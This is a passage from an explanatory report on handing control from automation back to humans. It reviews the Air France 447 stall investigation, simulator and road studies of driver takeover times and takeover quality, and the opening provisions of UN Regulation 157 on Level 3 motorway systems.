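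Two design features made matters worse. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and when the continuous stall warning began, the bars indicated a slight climb. The computers also discarded angle-of-attack readings when measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning in the deepest part of the stall. Lowering the nose could bring valid readings back and restart the warning, while raising it could stop the warning again, so a pilot relying on the warning could have wrongly concluded that raising the nose was helping. At least twice, the flying pilot responded to the restarted warning by pulling up.

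### Did automation cause the accident?

The BEA's sequence of causes starts with inconsistent airspeed readings. The pilots then destabilised the aircraft, failed to connect the loss of readings with the procedure for that fault, corrected the climb too little and too late, and did not recognise the approaching stall or the stall itself. The contributing factors the BEA names are gaps in training, weak coordination, the lack of a display showing the speed fault, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

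The autopilot disconnected because its speed data had become unreliable, and the control surfaces followed the pilots' commands throughout. Under Skraaning and Jamieson's classification, this was a systemic failure, in which bad inputs spread through equipment that otherwise worked as designed. The pilot's inputs put the aircraft into the stall, but the design of the handback made his task harder, so it is too simple to say that automation caused the crash. The people who wrote the safety rules had assumed that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. This crew did not steady the aircraft, so it could not move on to the procedure.

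The BEA examined 13 other cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. There was no sign that any crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Most crews held a cruising attitude or descended. Failing to use the procedure therefore cannot explain the crash of Flight 447 without that aircraft's sustained climb.

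The comparison also suggests that the accident was not inevitable once the autopilot had disconnected, but it does not show that the risk was small. Even if one crew in five would have lost control, 13 safe outcomes in a row would occur about 5% of the time. The cases were also not a random sample, since the investigators chose events for which they had enough data.

In the criminal case against Airbus and Air France, a lower court cleared both companies in 2023, finding imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). Because companies are responsible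 for equipment, procedures and training, even a final conviction would not show that automation in particular was the cause.

The accident shows that licences, thousands of flying hours and a watchful crew don't guarantee a safe takeover. One accident can't show how often professionals fail in this way, and because poor displays, surprise and missing training were all present, it can't show how much each contributed.

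### Lost skill or missing skill

Many people have read the crash as proof that automation had gradually eroded the pilots' flying skill, as Bainbridge feared it could. The two co-pilots had little recent practice at the controls in the busiest phases of flight. In the previous 30 days, the flying pilot had logged 61 hours but only two take-offs and one landing. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

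The BEA, however, puts more weight on skills the pilots had never properly acquired than on skills they had lost. Neither co-pilot had been trained in hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, and they had expected the warning and prepared their response. Returning to routine hand flying near airports would not have taught them these skills.

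For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

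These results fit the crew's failure to diagnose the loss of airspeed readings better than the violent stick inputs. But the study did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. It also tested them on a 747 in ordinary flight, which is a poor test of how they would handle an A330 near its maximum altitude after a shock.

### Changes to equipment and training

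Air France replaced its older Pitot probes within days of the crash, and the European regulator, EASA, later banned that model from the A330 and A340. In 2010 EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeed readings had been consistent for 30 seconds, because the autopilot could pitch the aircraft dangerously if the readings matched but were wrong. Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed and high-altitude flight, and required captains to name their deputies.

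The BEA issued 41 recommendations. It asked regulators to require practice in high-altitude stalls and to include surprise in training scenarios. It also asked them to review how the flight director reappears and how the stall warning goes silent, and to consider adding a dedicated message for this kind of fault and an angle-of-attack display.

Regulators changed their training rules over the following years. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In November 2013 it issued a rule requiring simulator training in full stalls, upset recovery and manual flight without reliable airspeed, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. Congress had already demanded better stall training after the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009, so Air France 447 was only part of the background to the rule. European rules that took effect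 in 2016 added upset prevention and recovery to airline training, and startle and surprise to training in crew teamwork.

Some experimental evidence supports training with surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) had 20 pilots practise handling faults in a simulator. Ten met the faults in a varied, unpredictable order, while the other ten had predictable practice. The first group took longer to identify failures during training but did better in a later test that surprised both groups. With ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the experiment could not show whether it would last until a real emergency years later.

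## How long drivers take to respond to a takeover request

The pilots of Flight 447 had no warning before control passed to them. A Level 3 car is supposed to warn its driver, so its designers have to decide how much warning is enough. Researchers have tried to find out by timing drivers' responses, nearly always in simulators.

### Five seconds or seven

Many of these experiments resemble one that Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) described in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a complete car body on a moving platform, with a three-lane motorway projected around them. The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h while they did a visual search task, half of them on a handheld screen and half on a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they could ignore the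 road until they received a takeover request.

After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the lane ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared on the dashboard. The middle lane was empty, so drivers could either brake or steer around the crash. Half of them had five seconds before reaching the crash, and half had seven. The analysis excluded four drivers whose eye movements showed unusual attention to the scenery, leaving 15 in the five-second group and 13 in the seven-second group.

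| Mean time after the request | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| First input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left after that input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |

Drivers given five seconds to take over acted sooner than those given seven, but less well, braking more and checking their mirrors less. The seven-second group made their first input only about 0.8 seconds later, so they still had about 1.2 seconds more to brake or change lanes.

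Seven seconds became a common choice for later experiments, and Liang and colleagues list it as the usual budget for distracted drivers. The original experiment by Gold's team only weakly supports treating seven seconds as enough. It compared only two budgets, and drivers with seven seconds still made riskier lane changes than a small group who had driven by hand throughout. At most, the results suggest that distracted drivers need seven seconds or more.

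### Drivers who choose their own moment

Drivers in Gold's study had to act to avoid a collision, but many handbacks from a Level 3 car should be calmer, such as those at a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) timed this calmer kind in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph in moderate traffic. On one drive they watched the automation, and on another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds a voice asked them to take control or to give it back. They faced no obstacle or deadline, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt safe.

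The median takeover time in the experiment was 4.57 seconds for drivers who were watching and 6.06 seconds for those who were reading, according to Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017). The median was 2.47 seconds in the 25 studies that the two researchers reviewed, most of which involved urgent takeovers. Some of the gap may come from the equipment, because drivers could switch modes with a button on a centre-console tablet, and finding a button can take longer than grabbing the wheel.

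Individual times varied widely around these medians. They ranged from 1.98 to 25.75 seconds for drivers who were watching and from 3.18 to 20.99 seconds for those who were reading, so the slowest response came from a driver who was not reading.

Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers rather than the average, and should avoid using experiments on emergencies to set the warning time for routine handbacks. In a news release, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017), Eriksson said that a seven-second warning could make drivers swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable when they are avoiding a crash but endangers others in ordinary traffic. Both lessons are sensible, but the long response times don't show how much warning drivers needed, because a driver who waited 25 seconds after being told there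 was no hurry might have managed it in three.

### What 129 studies have in common

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the request started a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds when they only had to brake for a bright red stop sign. Individual drivers' times must have varied even more, since each of the 520 figures is a group average.

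The team analysed the figures in three ways. The within-study analysis compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect, such as whether drivers held a device. These comparisons can show cause and effect, but each used only 4 to 17 studies. The between-study analysis correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover time across the whole collection. It used far more data, but its results could mislead. For example, drivers appeared to respond faster when the situation called for a more complex decision, probably because researchers had also made the complex situations more urgent.

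The last method, a linear mixed-effects model, estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant and accounted for differences between studies, such as slower drivers or different equipment. The model predicted a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a typical experiment, with an urgent situation, an audible request, a visual task and nothing in the driver's hands. The table shows how much each change from this baseline altered takeover time.

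| Change | Within-study average | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer budget, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to take into account | +0.49 s* | +0.43 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not tested |
| Audible request instead of visual only | −1.41 s* | −0.51 s |
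| Vibrating request instead of visual only | −1.41 s* | −0.35 s, when added to sound |

*Five or fewer studies.

Urgency and the use of handheld devices had large effects by all three methods. The evidence for the effect of experience is weaker than it looks, because the team tested it only within studies. The effect is still large enough to matter, since 92 of the 129 experiments put the same people through several conditions, and drivers who have already taken over once are likely to be quicker the next time in the same session.

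Drivers using handheld devices take over more slowly, largely because they have to put the device down first. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues describe a test on real roads in which a hidden person drove the car while participants believed it was automated. People took 5.0 seconds to switch off the system when reading a magazine, 3.5 when playing Tetris on a mounted screen, and 5.1 when they had turned round to search a bag on the back seat. Holding something affects braking less than steering, since braking doesn't need free hands. Gold's own experiment found no significant difference between the handheld tablet and the console, but with 28 drivers it could easily have missed one.

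Jarosch and colleagues found inconsistent results in their review for tasks that occupy the mind but leave the eyes and hands free. Some of these tasks seemed to keep drivers' attention off the road, while others may have kept drivers alert.

A driver looking elsewhere may not see a request that appears only on a display, which is a more serious problem than a slower average response. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which late detection raised the 95th percentile of response times, the time that only the slowest 5% exceeded, from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. They recommend signals that reach more than one sense. Once a request includes sound or vibration, though, further refinements to the signal seem to save little time, and Zhang and colleagues would rather focus on preparing drivers and giving them longer warnings.

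### Ability and willingness

Drivers take longer to respond when a car gives them more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Heikki Summala drew for braking in ordinary driving, between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with 30 seconds can finish reading a sentence, put the book away, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before taking over. Takeover time then includes the delay the driver chose as well as the time the driver needed.

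In an experiment by Payre and colleagues, which Eriksson cites, drivers responded faster when they had less time, but not fast enough to meet the shortest deadline. With a 30-second budget, they took 8.7 seconds on average at one request and 6.8 at another, which followed an emergency. With a two-second budget, they took 4.3 seconds, more than twice the time available.

Zhang's team found no consistent difference in takeover time between older and younger drivers, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Because simple reactions slow with age, this also suggests that takeover time does not mainly measure ability. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by starting promptly or by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

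Some of the time budget's effect also comes from how researchers measure takeover times. A driver with five seconds before a crash can't record a takeover time of eight seconds. If that driver never reacts, researchers usually leave the case out of the average, which makes drivers with short budgets look faster than they were.

Drivers don't always respond more slowly when given a longer time budget, and when they do, they use only part of the extra time. The studies tabulated by Liang and colleagues include one by Wu and co-workers in which mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. In another, by Huang and Pitts, takeover time barely changed when the budget rose from four seconds to seven (1.75 against 1.79 seconds). Shortening warnings to minimise takeover time would be a mistake, because the time remaining when the driver starts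 to act matters more, and in nearly all these studies it grew with the budget.

### The slowest drivers

The slowest drivers are the ones in danger, so an average takeover time of three seconds does not mean that a time budget of seven or ten seconds is enough for everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose together across 397 conditions, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the typical driver tend to slow the slowest drivers by more. In Gold's experiment, the standard deviation of steering times doubled from 0.66 to 1.33 seconds when the time budget rose from five seconds to seven.

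Takeover times also have a long right tail, because they can't be less than zero but some drivers take very long to respond. Eriksson's data roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which has this shape. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The logarithm of takeover time then has a variance of ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223, a standard deviation of 0.472 and a mean of ln 3 − 0.223/2 = 0.987. The logarithm of 7 seconds is (ln 7 − 0.987)/0.472 = 2.03 standard deviations above that mean, so about 2 drivers in 100 take longer than 7 seconds. The logarithm of 10 seconds is 2.78 standard deviations above the mean, so about 3 in 1,000 take longer than 10 seconds. The table gives the numbers for a million requests, for this population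 and two slower ones.

| Takeover time over | Mean 3 s, SD 1.5 s | Mean 4 s, SD 1.5 s | Mean 4 s, SD 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 44,000 | 97,000 | 137,000 |
| 7 s | 21,000 | 42,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 s | 2,700 | 3,400 | 15,000 |

A distraction that adds a second to drivers' mean response time can be much more dangerous than it sounds. If only the mean rises, the number of drivers who need more than ten seconds goes up by about a quarter. If the spread rises in proportion, as Zhang's correlation suggests it might, that number goes up more than fivefold.

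The number of very slow responses also depends on the shape of the curve. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the first column would put between one and two drivers in a million above ten seconds, rather than 2,700. Someone who assumed a bell curve could therefore conclude that a ten-second budget was almost perfectly safe.

The row for six seconds applies to the roadworks described earlier, where the driver had ten seconds and needed four of them to change lanes. In the first population, 44,000 drivers in a million would start too late to complete the lane change. Not all of them would crash, because some would brake instead, and a car that gets no response can slow down and stop. The numbers show how often a system would have to rely on something other than a prompt response from the driver.

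Experiments of the usual size are too small to check figures like these. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants. If each participant responded once and the first column were correct, about two-thirds of such experiments would include nobody who took longer than seven seconds, and 95% would include nobody who took longer than ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget.

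### Fitting the budget to the driver

A fixed time budget can be too short for one driver and needlessly long for another, so Liang and colleagues argue for an adaptive one. The car would predict how long the driver will take to respond in the current situation, then add a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows the driver's first deliberate input. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds in the studies the review tabulates, partly because researchers tested different situations and partly because they disagreed about what counts as a good takeover. Across most of those studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, so on average most of the recommended budget comes after the driver has started to act.

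Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) also studied the buffer in a simulator experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. In it, 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h. Each time, a crash lay seven seconds ahead. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. Before each request, the drivers did a memory task in which they pressed a button when a box appeared in the same place as it had a set number of steps earlier. Afterwards they rated the takeover and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

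Nobody crashed, but most drivers wanted longer than seven seconds. Drivers braked harder and were less satisfied in heavier traffic. Takeovers with a buffer of five or six seconds went best, and drivers who had taken longer to respond asked for more time in total. The team used these answers to derive a rule in which the car adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise.

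The finding about buffers is weaker than it appears. Every driver had seven seconds, so a buffer of five or six seconds means that the driver responded within one or two. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a long buffer from the effect of a quick response. The result may only show that people who respond quickly also drive well afterwards, for instance because they are more skilled or had an easier scene to deal with.

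The rule can also give less time to a driver who is predicted to be slower. A driver predicted to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets 8.40. The rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller, but these drivers had already said that seven seconds was too short. The team did not compare the rule with a longer fixed budget, such as nine seconds, which might have done just as well, and no participant drove with an adaptive budget.

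Adapting the budget is still a reasonable idea, particularly if the car can detect that the driver is holding something or has turned away from the road. For safety, though, the system would need to estimate how late this driver might plausibly be, not just the typical takeover time, and researchers know least about that part of the distribution. It would also have to sense the road far enough ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 260 metres in 9.35 seconds, and Liang and colleagues accept that a car cutting in suddenly leaves no time to adapt the budget.

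Too much warning may be a problem. In their review, Liang and colleagues draw the relation between budget and outcome as an upside-down U, in which results improve as the budget grows and then decline because the request loses its urgency or seems like a false alarm. They sketched this curve rather than fitting it to data. In their account, safety mostly levels off at long budgets, while efficiency and the driver's experience decline. One study they cite found that older people preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. The case for avoiding very short budgets is much stronger than the case for avoiding long ones.

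### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly without giving accurate response times. People who know they can't be hurt might respond more slowly than they would on a road, which would make the published times too long.

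Some records from real cars show shorter times. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The average time was 1.14 seconds overall and ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. But people who drive manufacturers' test cars are usually paid to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would respond.

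Most of the other limits make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary use. Laboratory volunteers are usually awake, sober and aware that someone is observing them. In the few studies that asked drivers to close their eyes before the request, takeover times rose by about 1.2 seconds, and real sleep could slow drivers far more. Takeover times fell by about half a second when drivers could anticipate the request, also in a handful of studies. Eriksson and Stanton's participants heard a request of one kind or the other at least every 45 seconds, and those in the adaptive-budget experiment never waited more than a minute. Someone who commutes for months without a request has much less reason to expect one.

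Drivers may respond worse after longer periods of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that simulator studies have found this, but that nobody yet knew how well the finding carried over to real roads. To find out, they tested 17 drivers on a test track. This is a useful step, but the group was again small and the drivers knew they were in an experiment.

The most serious omission from average takeover times is the drivers who never respond. Researchers leave them out, so a study can report a mean of three seconds even if one participant hit the obstacle without touching the controls. In the illustrative example, if one driver in 1,000 were asleep and didn't wake, there would be about 1,000 failures per million requests on top of the 2,700 drivers who take more than ten seconds, and a longer time budget wouldn't help most of those sleeping drivers. Zhang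 and colleagues asked researchers to publish every individual takeover time, not just means. That would give a better picture of slow volunteers, but measuring how often tired commuters fail to respond will require records from cars in everyday use.

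## How well people drive after taking over

A driver who starts steering two seconds after a takeover request has responded quickly but may still steer into another vehicle. Gold's experiment showed this trade-off between speed and quality. In a broader review, Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets tend to produce fast takeovers but poor control, partly because drivers overreact.

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, divide a takeover into physical, visual and cognitive processes that happen at the same time. The driver returns hands and feet to the controls, looks up and scans the road, and works out what is happening and what to do. Any of these can finish last. A driver who is eating may decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food. It is more dangerous when the hands are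 ready first, because the car responds to the wheel whether or not the driver has understood the scene. After the first input, the driver checks its effect and adjusts, so a poor first move can still be corrected if there is enough time.

### What the measures can hide

Takeover quality has no single measure. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, counted the measures in 71 papers, after setting aside 21 others that had no objective measure of quality. The table shows the main measures.

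| Measure | Papers using it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision: the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle at its current speed | 17 | Danger from vehicles beside or behind the car |
| Peak acceleration or braking along the road | 7 | Whether hard braking was necessary |
| Variation in lane position (standard deviation) | 19 | A driver who is barely steering yet |
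| Variation in steering angle (standard deviation) | 11 | Whether large movements were deliberate or clumsy |
| Number of collisions | 7 | Near misses |

Suppose one driver at the roadworks keeps to 100 km/h and changes lanes 70 metres before the cones, which gives a minimum time to collision of 2.5 seconds. Another brakes to 50 km/h and changes lanes at the same point, which gives about five seconds. The second driver did twice as well by this measure, even if a lorry close behind nearly hit the slowing car.

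Low peak braking can hide a failed takeover, because a driver who never reacts and hits a parked lorry brakes less hard before the impact than one who stops just in time. Collisions are the least ambiguous outcome, but they are usually too rare in a small experiment to distinguish between designs, and their number depends on how difficult the researchers made the scenario. Cao and colleagues found that researchers calculate measures with the same name in different ways, so figures from separate studies are often not comparable.

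### How long steering and gaze take to settle

Averages can hide how a driver's control changes from one second to the next. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) tracked those changes through the first minute after automation switched off. Participants, who had all used the simulator before, sat in a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome while the car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Drivers then had control for at least a minute before the automation came back on. The main analysis covered 37 people and compared the first handback on each drive.

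On average over that whole period of manual driving, drivers went slightly slower after handbacks that followed a long look away, but their lane position, steering reversals and share of gaze on the road centre did not differ significantly between the two drives.

The team also divided the first minute into five-second slices. On both drives, lane position varied little for the first ten seconds and drivers made few steering corrections. Both measures then rose sharply and did not settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the handback. Merat and colleagues interpret the calm start as a delay before drivers properly resumed steering, rather than as good control. Most drivers probably held the wheel still and corrected little until errors had built up. They are unlikely to have left the wheel alone altogether, because at 70 mph a car covers more than 300 metres in ten seconds, and if it were pointing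 just one degree off course it would drift sideways by more than the width of a lane.

Drivers' gaze depended more on what had triggered the handback. When the handback was scheduled, they looked at the road centre fairly steadily from the start. When it followed a long look away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to return their attention to the road, and their gaze stayed erratic for about 40 seconds. They also made fewer steering corrections, which Merat and colleagues regard as a sign of poorer control.

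The researchers concluded that drivers regain control better when they expect the handback. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of expectation from that of distraction, because in one of the two drives people got control back only after they had spent ten seconds looking elsewhere. Participants also did no purely manual drive for comparison, so the figure of 35 to 40 seconds is how long their steering took to stop changing, not how long it took to become as good as usual. A driver whose steering had not yet settled might still have been able to avoid a hazard.

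### What makes control better or worse

According to the review by McDonald and colleagues, time budget, repeated practice, silent failures and handheld tasks affect both takeover time and the driving that follows. The review lists other factors as affecting only the driving: the type of signal, the road environment, tasks that leave the hands free, the level of automation, trust, fatigue and alcohol. However, Zhang's meta-analysis found that sound and vibration signals shorten takeover time, so the type of signal affects both. A designer who tests only takeover time could easily miss the effects of fatigue or alcohol, because a tired or drunk driver may take the wheel promptly and then drive badly.

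McDonald and colleagues also found that drivers brake and steer after a takeover much as they do in an emergency during manual driving, only later. They therefore think that existing models of manual driving could be adapted to takeovers, especially models in which a driver responds once accumulated evidence of danger reaches a threshold. If they are right, much of the harm comes from drivers responding late rather than from braking or steering worse once they respond.

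Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments that measured the timing or quality of takeovers. Drivers took over less well if they had been doing something else before the request, particularly something that used the same resources as driving, such as reading, which occupies the eyes. There was only weak evidence that shorter time budgets made takeovers worse, which is surprising because the budget strongly affects takeover time. One possible reason is that drivers with less time act less carefully but also sooner, and starting sooner makes up for some of the lost time.

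Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no effect in the pooled results. This is evidence against only the displays that researchers had tried by then, and Weaver and DeLucia recommended exploring the idea further. They mainly advised giving drivers more time while the automation is still driving.

### Awareness and spare capacity

Distraction might impair a takeover because the driver doesn't know what is around the car, or knows but has too little attention left to deal with it. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two explanations. They analysed 466 takeovers in the adaptive-budget experiment's set-up, with a crash seven seconds ahead.

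The researchers measured situation awareness by asking drivers after each takeover how alert they had been before the request, how well they had understood the situation, how well they had anticipated the steps needed, and how much spare attention they had. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often drivers looked at the road, mirrors and dashboard, and how long their gaze rested in one place.

Spare capacity is what a driver can manage minus what the task demands. Drivers rated their abilities, such as reacting and changing lanes, then rated the mental, visual and time demands of the takeover. The glasses supplied further indicators, including how soon and for how long drivers looked at the side mirrors.

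The team trained a machine-learning model to predict each part of the takeover from the driver's age, experience, driving style and similar traits. They then added the measures of awareness or spare capacity and checked how much the model's typical error (root mean square error) fell.

| What the model predicted | Fall in error with awareness | Fall in error with spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8%* |
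| Time to first look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2%* |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4%* | 10.0% |
| Peak acceleration | 0.7%* | 13.9% |
| Peak braking | 2.6%* | 13.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.8%* | 3.0%* |

*Not statistically significant. A negative figure means that the error rose.

Awareness mainly helped predict the quick, almost reflexive steps of pressing the button and looking up. Spare capacity was a better predictor of takeover time and of how abruptly people drove afterwards. Drivers with less of it steered, accelerated and braked more sharply. Adding awareness to a model that already included spare capacity did little to improve its predictions of driving quality.

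The contrast is useful, but these measures can't establish cause and effect. Drivers rated their capacity after the takeover, so someone who had just braked hard might have called the task demanding because of that. The eye-tracking data have a similar weakness, since recording continued until the end of the lane change. In the analysis, long and frequent mirror checks count as signs of low capacity, but a careful driver might make them too. Awareness and capacity also overlap, because the awareness questionnaire included questions about spare attention.

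Neither set of measures significantly improved predictions of minimum time to collision, the outcome in the table closest to safety, so the study provides stronger evidence about smooth driving than about safe driving. Liang and colleagues do cite some support from an experiment by Agrawal and Peeta, in which awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or the smoothness of the manoeuvre, while mental stress made both worse.

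### On test tracks and real roads

Almost all of these results, like the takeover times, come from simulators. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, reports milder effects in a real Volvo. A second driver steered with hidden controls from the middle of the back seat, so participants thought the car was driving itself.

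The 17 drivers in the test-track study mentioned earlier followed another car until it changed lanes and revealed simulated roadworks marked with cones. They reached the roadworks once while driving manually, once after about 4.5 minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes. The takeover request came five or six seconds before the car in front moved aside. Nobody hit a cone, and people drove about as well after automation as they did in the manual run. After the longer automated period, four drivers needed a second attempt to switch the automation off, which was the only clear drawback of the extra time.

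Another experiment used half an hour of automation and a less expected hazard. The car in front swerved to reveal a balloon car or a stuffed rubbish bag in the lane. The takeover request came either 18 or 9 seconds before the participant's car would have reached the object, and always before the object came into view. Every driver avoided the object. Those with the earlier request often started braking before they could see it, and responded sooner than a comparison group using adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed. Those with the later request responded slightly later than the comparison group.

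The same hazard was much more dangerous without a takeover request. After 30 minutes of supervising a nearly flawless Level 2 system, 28% of 76 drivers hit the object, even though they were looking at the road. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer any earlier. Pipkorn argues that a clear request helps because it makes drivers certain that they have to act.

Pipkorn and co-workers also took 30 drivers onto public roads. Each driver received four requests to take over, with no staged hazard. All of them switched the automation off within ten seconds. But after 72% of the requests, drivers looked first at the instrument panel, where the request appeared, and about 5% switched to manual control without looking ahead at all. It took 15 seconds after the request for drivers to watch the road as much as they do in ordinary manual driving.

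Pipkorn attributes the gap between simulator and track results mainly to timing. In a typical simulator experiment, the request and the hazard appear together. A driver already in manual control can brake at once, while one returning from automation must first put something down and take hold of the wheel. Comparing the two drivers therefore counts preparation time as worse driving. On the test track, drivers had finished preparing before the hazard appeared.

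Simulators may also exaggerate the effect. Gold's team found that automation increased the force of drivers' manoeuvres notably more than it did in the test-track studies, and the lack of real motion might be one reason. The studies differed in both setting and timing, so they can't show how much each contributed, and Pipkorn proposes running an identical experiment in a simulator and on a test track. Timing probably accounts for more of the gap, because it fits McDonald and colleagues' finding that drivers respond in much the same way after automation, but later.

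The track results still don't show that takeovers with early requests are safe for the public. All the participants were Volvo employees, a safety driver or experimenter rode with them, and those at the roadworks had practised the scene. With only 17 drivers, having no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 16%.

Simulator and road results differ most on steering. Pipkorn cites studies on German motorways and in San Francisco traffic in which drivers soon steered and kept their lane about as well as in manual driving, so the 35 to 40 seconds found for steering in the Leeds simulator is a poor guide to how long everyone needs. The results for attention are fairly similar. Distracted drivers in the Leeds simulator took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, close to the 15 seconds found on Swedish roads.

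An early takeover request gives drivers time to get their hands back on the wheel, but doesn't ensure that they look where they are going. Pipkorn suggests that the car could use a camera facing the driver to keep the automation on until the driver has looked ahead. This would work only if the car could keep driving safely until then.

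## Level 3 cars: rules and products that rely on a driver in reserve

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already contains a version of Pipkorn's suggestion that automation should stay on until the driver has looked ahead. It sets out what a carmaker must show to get approval for an "automated lane keeping system", a Level 3 system for motorways. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The systems may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

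### A handback under Regulation 157

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one immediately if it detects a fault that stops it from meeting the rules, if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, or if the driver presses a pedal or switches on an indicator. It must also issue one as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a fallen load.

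A motorway exit is a planned event, so the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, driving on for ten seconds and then braking at 4 m/s² takes about 19 seconds and 520 metres. Unless the car slows down beforehand, it must therefore ask at least 520 metres before the exit. A driver who takes over and stays at 130 km/h covers that distance in about 14 seconds.

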